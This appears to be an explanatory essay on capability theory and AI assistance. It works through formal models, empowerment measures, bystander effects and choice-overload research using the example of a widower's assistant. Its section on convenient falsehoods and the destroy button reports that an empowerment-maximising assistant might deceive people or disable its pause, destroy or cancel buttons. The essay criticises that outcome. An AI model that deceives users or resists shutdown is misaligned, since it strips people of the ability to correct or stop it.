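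Their formula for improvements to Q* has a similar problem. It requires a new life to be better than some life that was already in Q*, so it can't be satisfied if Q* was empty. Yet London and Heidari themselves count helping someone across a threshold for the first time among the most significant benefits. The same small change would correct both formulas. As well as requiring that nothing valuable is lost, they should count any new life that no earlier option equalled or beat on the relevant ratings. This would include the part-time job and a first decent life but still exclude the caravan.

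A more serious difficulty is that London and Heidari's definition can count a change as assistance even when it leaves someone only one life to choose. Suppose the assistant arranges a transfer to an office near Tomas's daughter, which gives him a life rated (3,3) but makes every other life impossible. The new life is at least as good as each life in M on both values, so the replacement condition holds. If the life is also decent, the threshold condition holds too, and the result counts as assistance. Elementary evaluation has a similar fault because it values a set by its best option, though in London and Heidari's model there can be several best options.

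Designers could add freedom of choice to Tomas's values. London and Heidari note that earlier researchers listed it as one dimension of well-being. If designers describe each life together with its alternatives, as in Sen's refined functionings, the transfer would score badly on this value and could violate the replacement condition. But this protects Tomas only if he cares about having a choice. Someone who hadn't thought about it could lose all their alternatives without any loss appearing in the model.

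London and Heidari add that an AI system's errors can do more harm when a person relies on it. Once Tomas depends on the assistant for something central to his life plan, its errors can damage that plan, even if the task used to be trivial. The same applies to the meal planner's user once he can no longer shop without it.

### The wrong train

Sometimes a helper can serve a person's life plan only by interfering with what that person is doing. London and Heidari adapt a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A woman who wants to take the A train uptown is talking with a friend on a subway platform. She is so absorbed in the conversation that when a downtown train arrives, she says goodbye and jumps on. Her friend follows her, grabs her hand and drags her off. She is annoyed until he explains that it was the wrong train.

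The friend was acting paternalistically, but most people would say he was right to do so. London and Heidari give four conditions for such interference, of which the first three come from Goldman:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose, given their own values, if they were well informed and had considered the matter.
2. The person is unaware of some fact that would lead them to make that choice.
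3. The helper has no way, in the circumstances, to tell them so that they can choose for themselves.
4. The burden of the interference does not outweigh the risk of leaving them alone.

All four must hold. The friend on the platform would have gone too far if he had stopped the whole train from leaving or injured her to keep her off it.

Suppose Tomas is about to send his gift to an account that a fraudster has opened in the hospice's name. The assistant knows that he wants the money to reach the hospice, but Tomas doesn't know that the account is fake. If he is at the keyboard, the assistant can tell him, so blocking the payment isn't justified. If he scheduled the payment for three in the morning and is asleep, holding it until he wakes up seems to satisfy all four conditions. Blocking the real gift would not satisfy them, because Tomas knows what the gift will cost him and no missing fact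 would change his mind.

A conversational assistant will rarely be in the friend's position, because it can usually write to the person before it acts. It is also less likely than a friend to know what the person wants. London and Heidari stress that helpers often misjudge other people's values, and that their own argument does not mean AI systems should be paternalistic by design. Most of the examples they find acceptable are restrictions people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them sending messages when drunk, or a scam-call filter that an older person installs "in a cool hour".

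London and Heidari use the same model to describe several other wrongs. Coercing Tomas means threatening to make his options worse, and deceiving him means misrepresenting them. Because information counts as a resource, an assistant could deprive him of the four-day week by hiding it from him, without changing his job. Exploiting him means steering him towards what benefits somebody else materially. Domination, the most general of these wrongs, means having enough power over his information or circumstances to make him do what you want regardless of his life plan.

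That definition of domination comes close to Pettit's point about freedom that depends on favour, but the two conditions on permissible interaction do not fully capture his point, because they compare what Tomas can reach before and after an interaction. An assistant that could block his payments, but had so far let them all through, might leave all his options in place and meet both conditions. It is also unclear under these conditions whether declining to help takes anything away from him, since that depends on whether the help was already among his resources.

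### Limits of the model

London and Heidari restrict the model to adults who are competent to make their own decisions. The model describes their options at the time of the interaction and leaves out how actions and capabilities affect each other over a lifetime. This matters for the choice between paying Tomas's bills and teaching him to pay them. If the designers look at a single evening, the lessons hardly expand his options, while having the bills paid frees him to do something else. If they look at a year, the lessons may expand his options more. London and Heidari say that the choice of time span is an ethical matter and leave it open.

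The model also assumes that a person's values are fixed. Suppose Tomas stops caring about living near his family after months of talking with the assistant about savings. Security is then his only value, M contains only the life in which he keeps his job, and the assistant could let him lose the chance to move without violating the replacement condition. If the designers used his earlier values, the same loss would violate it. The model gives no way to decide which values to use, or to object to how the assistant changed them.

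In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects more generally that accounts of assistance, including London and Heidari's, assume the person already has a goal or life plan for the assistant to advance. In the largest decisions, people may still be finding out what a possible future means to them, and an assistant that ranks their options influences what they come to want. Ji would therefore also judge the assistant by whether people can still understand, question and revise the futures it presents.

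This is a fair criticism of M, because no one can work out M without knowing the person's values. It is less fair to the model as a whole, because the entitlement to a decent life in Q* exists partly so that people can form and revise their plans. A few months after the funeral, Tomas may have no settled ratings for security and family, so designers would have little basis for claiming to know his M. They could still use Q* to check that he is safe, solvent and in touch with other people while he decides what he wants.

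Another limit is that the replacement condition does not account for consent. London and Heidari apply their criteria to the options a person has before choosing, not to the life they end up with. This is sensible, since every choice closes off alternatives, and Tomas does himself no wrong by giving up his job. But an assistant that hands in his notice because he asked it to changes his resources in the same way as one that does so on its own initiative. The formula treats the two cases alike because it does not include who made the decision. To tell them apart, designers must treat his instruction as his own choice and apply the condition only to what the assistant does without his instruction.

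London and Heidari also say they do not currently intend anyone to code the model and automate compliance with it. They expect that doing so would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. The examples above show some of these, since the assistant would need to know Tomas's considered values, every life he could reach, and how each life rates. They want developers to use the model early in design, and they planned teaching material and workshops to help them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does propose a capability-inspired objective for AI systems to pursue, but it uses a different measure.

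### An audit without a formula

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, describe how developers can apply the capability approach to a system while building it. Their main question is which conversion factors the designers assume users have. They offer no formal model, and they note that London and Heidari had a different aim, which was to formalise ethical concerns.

They illustrate it with an algorithm that American health services used to identify high-risk patients. It used past spending on health care to estimate how ill someone was, and rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care when they need it, and the designers wrongly assumed that everyone could.

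Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit in four steps. The developers first document how they built the system. Software then searches the documents for passages relevant to conversion factors. Next, ethicists or social scientists compare these passages with what users would need in order to benefit. Finally, they meet the developers to discuss how to change the design.

In Ratti and Graves's example, a company uses AI to choose which patients with diabetes should receive prepared meals. The auditors might find that the company assumes every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which people in insecure housing may not have. If the company measures success by patients' own glucose tests, it may also assume they know more about health than many of them do. For Ratti and Graves, the system should also expand patients' ability to make their own health decisions, so better blood sugar alone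 would not show that it had succeeded. *CARE* (2026), a framework for assessing reproductive-health technologies, takes a related approach and adds the tool's design to the list of conversion factors.

Such an audit examines the design for a whole group of users and measures success against Nussbaum's central capabilities instead of each person's values. It could reveal that people who have just lost a spouse can't use an assistant's bill-paying feature because it requires passwords they never had. The audit would not show whether Tomas would rather move near his daughter or keep his job. To learn that, the developer would need something like M and some way for Tomas to say what belongs in it.

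The audit also seems easier to carry out than London and Heidari's tests, because nobody has to list all the lives a user could lead. Its weak point is the automated search, which can flag an assumption about users only if the documents contain a trace of it. Developers are least likely to write down the assumptions they don't know they are making. The auditors would have to notice themselves that nobody had mentioned customers with frozen accounts.

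## Empowerment as a measurable stand-in for capability

An audit can improve an assistant's design, but training an assistant on capability requires a score that software can compute thousands of times without consulting anyone. The closest measure in machine learning is empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Software can compute it without a list of central capabilities or knowledge of the user's life plan, the inputs that made London and Heidari's model so hard to automate.

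### Two buttons

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, borrowing from the theory of communication. In that theory, a channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a telephone line, and its capacity is the most information it can carry. They treated a person's surroundings as a channel. The person sends a signal by acting, and it arrives as the state of the world some time later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

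Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the definition as a formula. For a person in situation s:

empowerment(s) = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the person's sequence of actions and S is the state that results. H(S), the entropy of S, is how uncertain an observer would be about the result. H(S | A) is how uncertain the observer would still be after learning what the person did. The difference measures how much the result depends on the person's actions.

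Suppose someone has two buttons for the heating and presses each of them half the time:

| What the buttons do | H(S) | H(S \| A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always turns the heating on, the other always turns it off | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each does its own job nine times in ten, and the opposite otherwise | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Both turn the heating on or off at random | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

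The maximum in the formula ranges over all the ways the person could choose between actions. Someone who always presses the left button still has 1 bit of empowerment if the buttons are reliable, because they could change the result by pressing the other one. Empowerment resembles capability in this respect. Sen's fasting man has influence over whether he eats, although he never uses it, and the starving woman has none.

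### Clearing a path

Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to measure how much control an agent has, and Du and colleagues used the measure to train an assistant that increases somebody else's control. In their example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects so that the person can walk. Du and colleagues wanted the second kind of help, so they gave the assistant a reward with two parts. One covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the other is the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight that the designers choose.

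This assistant doesn't try to work out where the person wants to go. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so the robot opens B and C. This gives the person access to both reachable places.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses a person's goal from their movements and helps them reach it. In a simulation, blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see which square the person wanted to reach. When the guessing assistant had to choose between two candidate goals and one of them was right, both assistants always succeeded, but the person needed an average of 2.6 steps with the guessing assistant and 4.8 with the empowering one. When neither candidate was right, the guessing assistant succeeded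 only 55% of the time, while the empowering assistant still always succeeded because it did not rely on candidate goals.

The guessing assistant failed by putting a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that wrongly guessed that Tomas meant to sell his house could do similar damage by cancelling the roof repairs.

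Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls but had no information about the site's location. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained on this substitute and 17% of the time with one trained without it.

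Players also rated their control of the lander higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked. Players' comments suggest that the copilot, which roughly doubled their success, made the lander steadier but left them less control over the sideways thrusters.

When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing at all. A hovering lander can still go almost anywhere, unlike one that has landed. Tomas would have the same problem with an assistant that opposed every commitment to keep his options open.

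### From what people could do to what they do

Simulating random continuations works for a lander with six controls, but becomes impractical as situations grow more complicated. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of empowerment that is easier to estimate. The paper compares a good assistant to a parent who helps a child make decisions that matter, instead of prescribing the best outcome.

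Their measure, effective empowerment, drops the maximum from Klyubin's formula. It measures how much influence people's current behavior has, added up over time with later influence counting for less. This is easier to estimate because researchers can observe what people do but not everything they might have done. An assistant trained on this measure outperformed earlier methods in grid simulations, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

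Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, raising a person's effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well they do on average by their own standards. The person must act roughly rationally and be able to reach every state eventually, and the assistant must look far enough ahead. The proof also assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, so someone is as likely to want a cold house as a warm one. That may be a reasonable starting point in a grid where any square could be the goal, but it describes Tomas's goals poorly.

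Dropping the maximum also removes much of the resemblance to capability. If the fasting man is certain to refuse food, neither his actions nor the result varies, so his effective empowerment over his dinner is zero, the same as the starving woman's. Most people are less predictable, so the measure will rarely be exactly zero, but it falls as their behaviour becomes more regular. If Tomas always leaves the bills to his assistant, his power to take them back adds almost nothing to the score. Myers and colleagues made empowerment easier to measure by leaving out the options a person doesn't use, but those options are what distinguish a capability from a functioning.

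### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method that uses effective empowerment to train language models like the one behind Tomas's assistant. Programmers often complain that an assistant suggests a long block of code, which they accept and then have to repair where the assistant guessed wrong. Empower trains the assistant to write whatever is predictable and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

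Let p be the probability, according to a language model, that the next i tokens (words or pieces of words) are the ones the person actually wrote. Empower picks the largest i for which

−log₂ p < η

where η is a threshold set by the designers. This is the longest stretch of text whose probability stays above 2^−η. If η is 0.32, the probability must stay above about 80%.

Suppose Tomas is writing to the hospice and has typed "I would like to". The words "make a donation of" might have a probability of 85%, but adding any particular sum would bring the probability of the whole phrase below 5%. An assistant trained with this threshold would suggest the four words and leave the sum to him.

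To train such an assistant, Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution, and cut each solution at a random point. The untrained assistant estimated how predictable the rest was without seeing the problem, so it could count as predictable only what followed from the code already written. They then trained the assistant to produce just the predictable stretch. The method needs no ratings from users or text written by people, since another language model wrote the solutions.

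Predictability is connected to empowerment because a word can't influence the later text by more than the uncertainty about which word it will be. Predictable words therefore have little influence, and a programmer who leaves them to the assistant has more time for the others. But an unpredictable word can also have little influence. Nobody can predict whether Tomas will end his letter with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", and nothing depends on it. Empower would stop there too, which is harmless but has little to do with his control over anything.

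Eighteen programmers tried the method in a double-blind study. Each worked on a short problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. In this study η was 4, so the probability only had to stay above about 6%, a much looser threshold than 80%. Ellis and colleagues chose this setting because people in a pilot study had tended to prefer it.

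Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the other assistant. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9. More participants also found Empower's suggestions relevant, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

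These results suggest that people like an assistant that interrupts them less and leaves them less to fix. They are weaker evidence about capability. Participants never worked alone again after using the assistants, so the data can't distinguish those who learned from the suggestions from those who merely accepted them.

Ellis and colleagues also ran a larger test on 554 competition problems, with a language model as the programmer. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other training methods and length limits they tried.

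| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every pairing, though one lead was within the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over an ordinary fine-tuned assistant, but its tables show a gain of about that size only in the most favourable comparison, 28.2% against 9.7%.

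How often people accept an assistant's suggestions can be a misleading measure of how useful it is. With Llama models as both programmer and assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, but only 32% from the Empower assistant. Yet it solved 15.6% of problems with the untrained assistant and 28.2% with the Empower assistant.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence comes from small programming exercises. They expect the method to work for other writing, and also for assistants that take a person's predictable actions for them. The second extension is riskier. A programmer sees each suggestion and can refuse it, but an assistant that acts on predictions may not give Tomas that chance. If he has approved the gas bill every month for a year, his approval in March is almost certain and carries almost no information,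 but it is still what makes the payment his decision. An assistant that paid the bill for him would take that decision away, and it would take away more of his decisions as it got better at predicting him.

### Counting the goals within reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham wanted a measure closer to Sen's idea. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they cite his work as their inspiration and object that channel capacity has no clear connection with people's ability to attain goals. Their own measure starts from a set of possible goals, each of which is simply a condition the world might be in, such as "the gas bill is paid". The assistant doesn't need to know which of them a person has. For each goal it estimates C, the chance that the person would attain it if they wanted to, with a deduction for delay. It raises each chance to a power ζ greater than 1, adds the results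 and takes the logarithm:

power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

With ζ = 2, a person who could attain any of three goals with a chance of 0.9 has more power than one who could attain any of six with a chance of 0.5:

| Goals within reach | Sum of chances | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.43 | 1.28 bits |
| Six at 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.58 bits |

If the formula used the chances themselves, the six unreliable goals would score higher. Squaring reverses the order because it shrinks small chances proportionally more than large ones. This makes precise Robeyns's suggestion that capabilities can be more or less robust. Because the formula takes a logarithm, power over unrelated parts of life adds up. If Tomas can reliably choose among four uses for his savings and, independently, between two plans for the garden, he has eight combinations, and his power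 is 2 bits plus 1 bit, or 3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of the formula from a list of conditions that they think a measure of power should satisfy, but these conditions don't determine the value of ζ. They argue for 2 by symmetry. With two reliable buttons for two different results, a person has 1 bit. If the same result follows whichever button they press, they have 0. If the result is random whichever button they press, chance determines it as fully as the person did in the first case, so Heitzig and Potham think the score should be −1, which requires ζ = 2. Channel capacity would give 0 in both of the last two cases. The argument is neat but not compelling, because designers don't have to treat chance as a rival to the person. In the example above, ζ need not be exactly 2, since any value greater than about 1.18 would put the three reliable goals first.

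The measure fits Sen's examples much better than effective empowerment does. The assistant estimates that the fasting man would eat if he wanted to, but that the starving woman would not eat even if she wanted to. This is close to Pettit's test of freedom.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for conversion factors, because the chances it uses depend on how people actually behave rather than how a perfectly rational person would. Suppose Tomas's bank lets him move his savings at any time, through a menu he has never found. Channel capacity counts this option in full, since some sequence of clicks would use it, while Heitzig and Potham's measure counts it for little, since he would probably fail. For the same reason, an assistant that used their measure would not keep adding options to a menu without limit, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting.

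The measure is still theoretical, however. Heitzig and Potham prove what it implies in small invented situations. They leave to a companion paper how to estimate the measure in large situations and whether the resulting assistants behave well.

### What the bits leave out

One of Heitzig and Potham's conditions is that power depends only on how many goals a person could attain and with what chances, not on which goals they are. Suppose Tomas can reliably make his gift to the hospice or take a holiday in Norway, which gives him 1 bit of power. If the assistant found him two more holidays but made the gift impossible, he would have three reliable goals and his power would rise to 1.58 bits. London and Heidari's replacement condition would rule out this exchange unless Tomas agreed to it.

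How designers describe goals also affects the result. If they list a trip to Norway in June and a trip in July as separate goals, Tomas's measured power increases without his gaining anything he cares about. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal instead of making a separate list. But somebody must still decide how finely to distinguish those states, which raises the same problem.

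They treat goals equally because an assistant that ranked them would need to understand what each goal means to people, and they think it safer for the assistant to rely on what it can work out from the structure of a situation. They mention a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. That would help with Norway in July, but an unlikely goal can still be important. Tomas will make the gift once, if at all, and it may matter more to him than everything he does every week.

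These measures also fail to distinguish skills from tools. In Nussbaum's terms, they measure combined capabilities, regardless of how much of each is internal. Suppose Tomas might want to do any of four things with his money. He has a 0.9 chance of managing each with the assistant's help, but only 0.2 without it. After lessons, his chance would be 0.8 with or without the assistant. If the assistant never fails, continued dependence scores 1.70 bits and the lessons score 1.36, so by these scores the assistant should not teach him.

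Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting this by having the assistant assume that it might stop working. If Tomas has a 30% chance of being without it, his overall chance under dependence falls to 0.69, which scores 0.93 bits, less than the lessons score. The two options score equally when the chance of failure is about one in seven. The correction seems right, because it gives designers a reason to value skills without valuing them for their own sake. But the more reliable the company makes its product, the weaker the case for teaching Tomas anything.

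The measures also ignore the value a person may find in doing something themselves. After his wife's funeral, Tomas has forty letters of condolence to answer. His replies will be short and much alike, so Empower would offer to write most of each one and leave him the sentence or two that differs, which the method treats as the important part. But he may feel that writing every word is how he thanks people and thinks about his wife. Empower could assume that saving a programmer from typing boilerplate is a benefit, because programmers rarely care about typing it. An assistant helping Tomas would have to find out whether he cares about writing the whole letter.

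### People who are not the user

Tomas's assistant can also increase his options by reducing somebody else's. If his bank branch offers two appointments a week for bereaved customers, and the assistant books both so that he can choose later, another widower has to wait.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. An assistant disempowers a bystander, on their definition, if the bystander's actions have less influence on what happens than they would have had alongside a reference assistant. In their experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random. They built small grids in which a user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals while an assistant moved boxes around for the user's benefit. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted the layouts in which the bystander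 lost influence:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. One pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stayed on the goal. Another narrowed the passage and stood in it.

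An assistant trained to empower the user did less damage than one trained to infer the user's goal, but the difference was statistically significant only when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap in the last row was large because the empowering assistant assumed the bystander would move at random and planned around this, while the other assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. If they are right, part of the protection came from how the researchers modelled the bystander and might disappear with a different model.

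These percentages depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that moves boxes at random. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment because the random assistant would sometimes have freed them, though many people would call it a failure to help rather than a harm. The percentages therefore include both kinds of case, and an assistant that did nothing might also have scored badly.

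Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at the 106 layouts, out of 110, in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They note that there is no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

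Heitzig and Potham include everybody from the start and give the most weight to those with the least power. A setting in their formula, ξ, determines how much more weight those people get. With ξ = 1, no gain to one person who has 1 bit of power would justify reducing another person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 2, not even gains to three such people would justify it. This resembles Nussbaum's threshold but is weaker, because gains to enough other people could still outweigh the loss.

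### Convenient falsehoods and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also describe ways an assistant that followed their measure might behave badly, such as giving people false beliefs about one another. Suppose Tomas and his neighbours share a lane that needs resurfacing, and each would pay only if he expected the others to. An assistant that served them all could tell each of them that the others had already agreed. They would all pay, the lane would be resurfaced, and everybody could attain more goals than if they had known the truth. London and Heidari would call this deception, whatever the result. Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty when people's beliefs differ from the assistant's own predictions. This would discourage such lies, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh the penalty.

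The assistant might also resist being destroyed. Heitzig and Potham analyse a system with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. Each working button gives the person another choice and so adds 1 bit to their power. But the person has less power while the system is paused, and permanently less once they have destroyed it. In one example, the person has 100 bits with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button working if the person's chance of pressing it at any given step is below about one in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it.

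A difference of 10 bits is enormous, since it means that the system makes about a thousand times as many goals attainable, but the result does not depend on so large a difference. By the paper's approximate formula, a system whose help was worth only 1 bit would still disable the destroy button unless the chance of the person pressing it at each step was below about half a percent.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases people's power overall. They say much the same about the false beliefs. But suppose Tomas decides to cancel his subscription and manage with his daughter's help, and the assistant disables the cancel button because it calculates, perhaps correctly, that he will be able to do less without it. Its formula counts his ability to cancel as 1 bit among many, so gains elsewhere can outweigh its loss. Pettit's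 argument about favour then applies to every other option the assistant gives him, since he would have those options only on terms he could no longer refuse. A designer who used this measure would need a separate rule that the assistant may not disable the cancel button, whatever the total.

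## When more options leave people worse off

According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, another set of course notes, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) rejects the common assumption that an extra option is harmless because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. If that assumption is right, designers can safely let an assistant offer Tomas everything it finds.

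Sen's malaria example showed that people can be better off with fewer options, but nobody wanted the option that disappeared. Cases where people end up worse off because they gain an option they might sensibly take are harder to explain. If capability just means having more options, these cases are counterexamples to the idea that more capability is better.

### Four ways an option can do harm

Each extra option takes time and effort to consider, and people may respond by putting off the decision. Suppose Tomas has to choose a headstone for his wife. The mason shows him two designs he likes equally, and the assistant then finds four more that are just as good. Any of the six would do, but comparing them is painful, so he puts off the choice for another month.

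*Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) models this. The probability that a person picks an option is that option's share of the list's total attractiveness, raised to a power p greater than 1. With several options, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the person puts off deciding. For n equally attractive options, that chance is 1 − n^(1−p). If p is 1.5, Tomas has a 29% chance of putting off the decision with two designs and a 59% chance with six.

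The model also implies that Tomas would be less likely to delay if one of the two designs were worse. If that design were only a third as attractive as the other, his chance of delaying would fall from 29% to 23%. So an assistant trained to stop people putting things off could learn to replace good options with poor ones.

An option can also tempt people. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, gave each option two numbers. One, u, is how good the person thinks it is when nothing is tempting them. The other, t, is how strongly it attracts them when it is in front of them. The value of a list is then:

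value = (the highest u + t on the list) − (the highest t on the list)

The person takes the option with the highest u + t, and the list is worth that option's u minus the effort of resisting anything more tempting. For Tomas, leaving his savings alone might have a u of 10 and a t of 0, so if he has no other option, the list is worth 10. Then the assistant shows him a caravan with a u of 4 and a t of 5. He still leaves his savings alone, because that option totals 10 and the caravan totals 9, but subtracting 5 for the effort of resisting leaves the list worth only 5, so he is worse off for having seen the caravan. If the caravan's t were 8, he would buy it, and the list would be worth 4.

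Having an extra option can weaken a person's position in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and David Velleman's philosophical essay *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992, uses one of Schelling's examples. A union leader whose members will not let him accept a pay cut is in a strong position, because the employer knows he cannot give way. If the members allow him to offer a cut, the employer may insist on one. He must then accept the cut or call a strike, and either leaves him worse off than if he had never been free to offer a cut.

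This could happen to Tomas when he replaces his boiler. An installer asks for £3,400. While the bank has frozen the savings account, Tomas can truthfully say that he has only £3,000, and the installer settles for that. If the assistant had arranged an overdraft and the installer knew about it, the price would have stayed at £3,400. His house is cold, so he would be right to pay it, but he would have saved £400 without the overdraft. An assistant that arranged one should at least keep it private.

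An offer can also make people justify something that needed no justification before. In Velleman's example, you are absent from a dinner by default until someone invites you. After that, you can stay away only by declining. You may be glad to accept and still wish that nobody had asked you. The Pomona College notes describe a more serious case of Dworkin's. Once parents can find out whether a fetus has Down's syndrome and can legally end the pregnancy, having a child with the condition becomes more a matter of choice, and other people may expect them to explain it.

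Velleman applies the point to euthanasia. He argues that offering patients the choice to die would harm some of them, even if patients always knew whether they would be better off dead. People normally take a sick person's existence as given. Once the patient can choose to die, relatives may see his survival as his own decision and expect him to justify it when his care is expensive and distressing for them. If he can't satisfy them, he may lose their respect and company, which may be most of what still makes his life worth living. He might then rationally choose to die, even though he would have been best off if he had never been offered the choice.

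For Tomas, the stakes are lower. Suppose he and his daughter both read the assistant's messages about the upkeep of his house. One evening it mentions that a flat near her is for sale and asks whether he would like to move. Until then he could stay in his house without giving a reason, but now staying means telling his daughter that he would rather not live near her.

### Six jams or twenty-four

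Most experiments on this subject concern the burden of deciding, which psychologists call choice overload. In the best known, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery store on two Saturdays, with either six or 24 jams on display. Customers who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off a jar. *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000) reports that the larger display attracted 60% of passing customers and the smaller one 40%, but 30% of the people who stopped at the smaller display bought jam, compared with 3% at the larger one. Out of every hundred passers-by, about twelve bought jam when there were six kinds and two when there were 24.

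In the blog post *Not the jam study again*, Collins argues that later research gives people good reason to stop telling this story, or at least to qualify it heavily. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants, and found that the average effect of having more options was virtually zero. Some experiments found strong overload and others found none, while in others people chose more readily or were more satisfied when they had more options. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify any condition sufficient to produce overload.

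They had already looked for such conditions in three studies of their own with 598 participants, published as *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*. Among other things, they tested whether overload depended on how attractive the options were on average and on whether participants tended to hold out for the perfect one. Overload did not appear in most of these experiments, and when it did, according to the British Psychological Society, only the need to justify one's choice increased it. This somewhat supports Velleman's concern with justification, although his patients would have to explain what they declined rather than what they picked.

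A later meta-analysis had more success in explaining the variation. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from earlier research, covering 7,202 people, and found four factors that reliably affect whether a large selection causes overload:

- **Difficulty of the task:** for example, people are short of time or have many features to compare.
- **Complexity of the set:** for example, no option is clearly the best.
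- **Uncertain preferences:** people don't already know what they like.
- **Goal:** people have to choose something and are not just looking around.

A long list is more likely to overload Tomas when he is choosing an investment fund than when he is choosing plants for the garden. Funds differ in fees, risk and how soon he can withdraw his money, and none is best in every respect. He has never thought about what he wants from a fund, and he has to pick one. With plants, he knows what he likes and enjoys browsing, so he would probably be happy with a long list. If designers set one maximum length for every list, it would therefore be wrong for one of these decisions.

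Later work suggests that choice overload is real but that too little choice is the more common problem. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that a large field experiment on Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, produced evidence of when extra options put shoppers off. Wikiversity's *Overchoice and motivation* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Reutskaja and colleagues in which feeling that one had too little choice predicted dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling that one had too much. A designer who shortens every list to be safe may therefore cause the more common problem.

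Most of this research is about shopping and measures how people react soon after choosing. Tomas may keep a fund for twenty years, so a confusing afternoon could be worth it if he ends up with a better fund. A purchase rate also does not show whether people got what they wanted, since some of the customers who left the larger display without jam may not have needed any.

### Counting options and weighing them

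Whether harmful options are a problem for capability theorists depends on how they compare sets of options. The simplest method is to count. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that it follows from three conditions that look harmless:

1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
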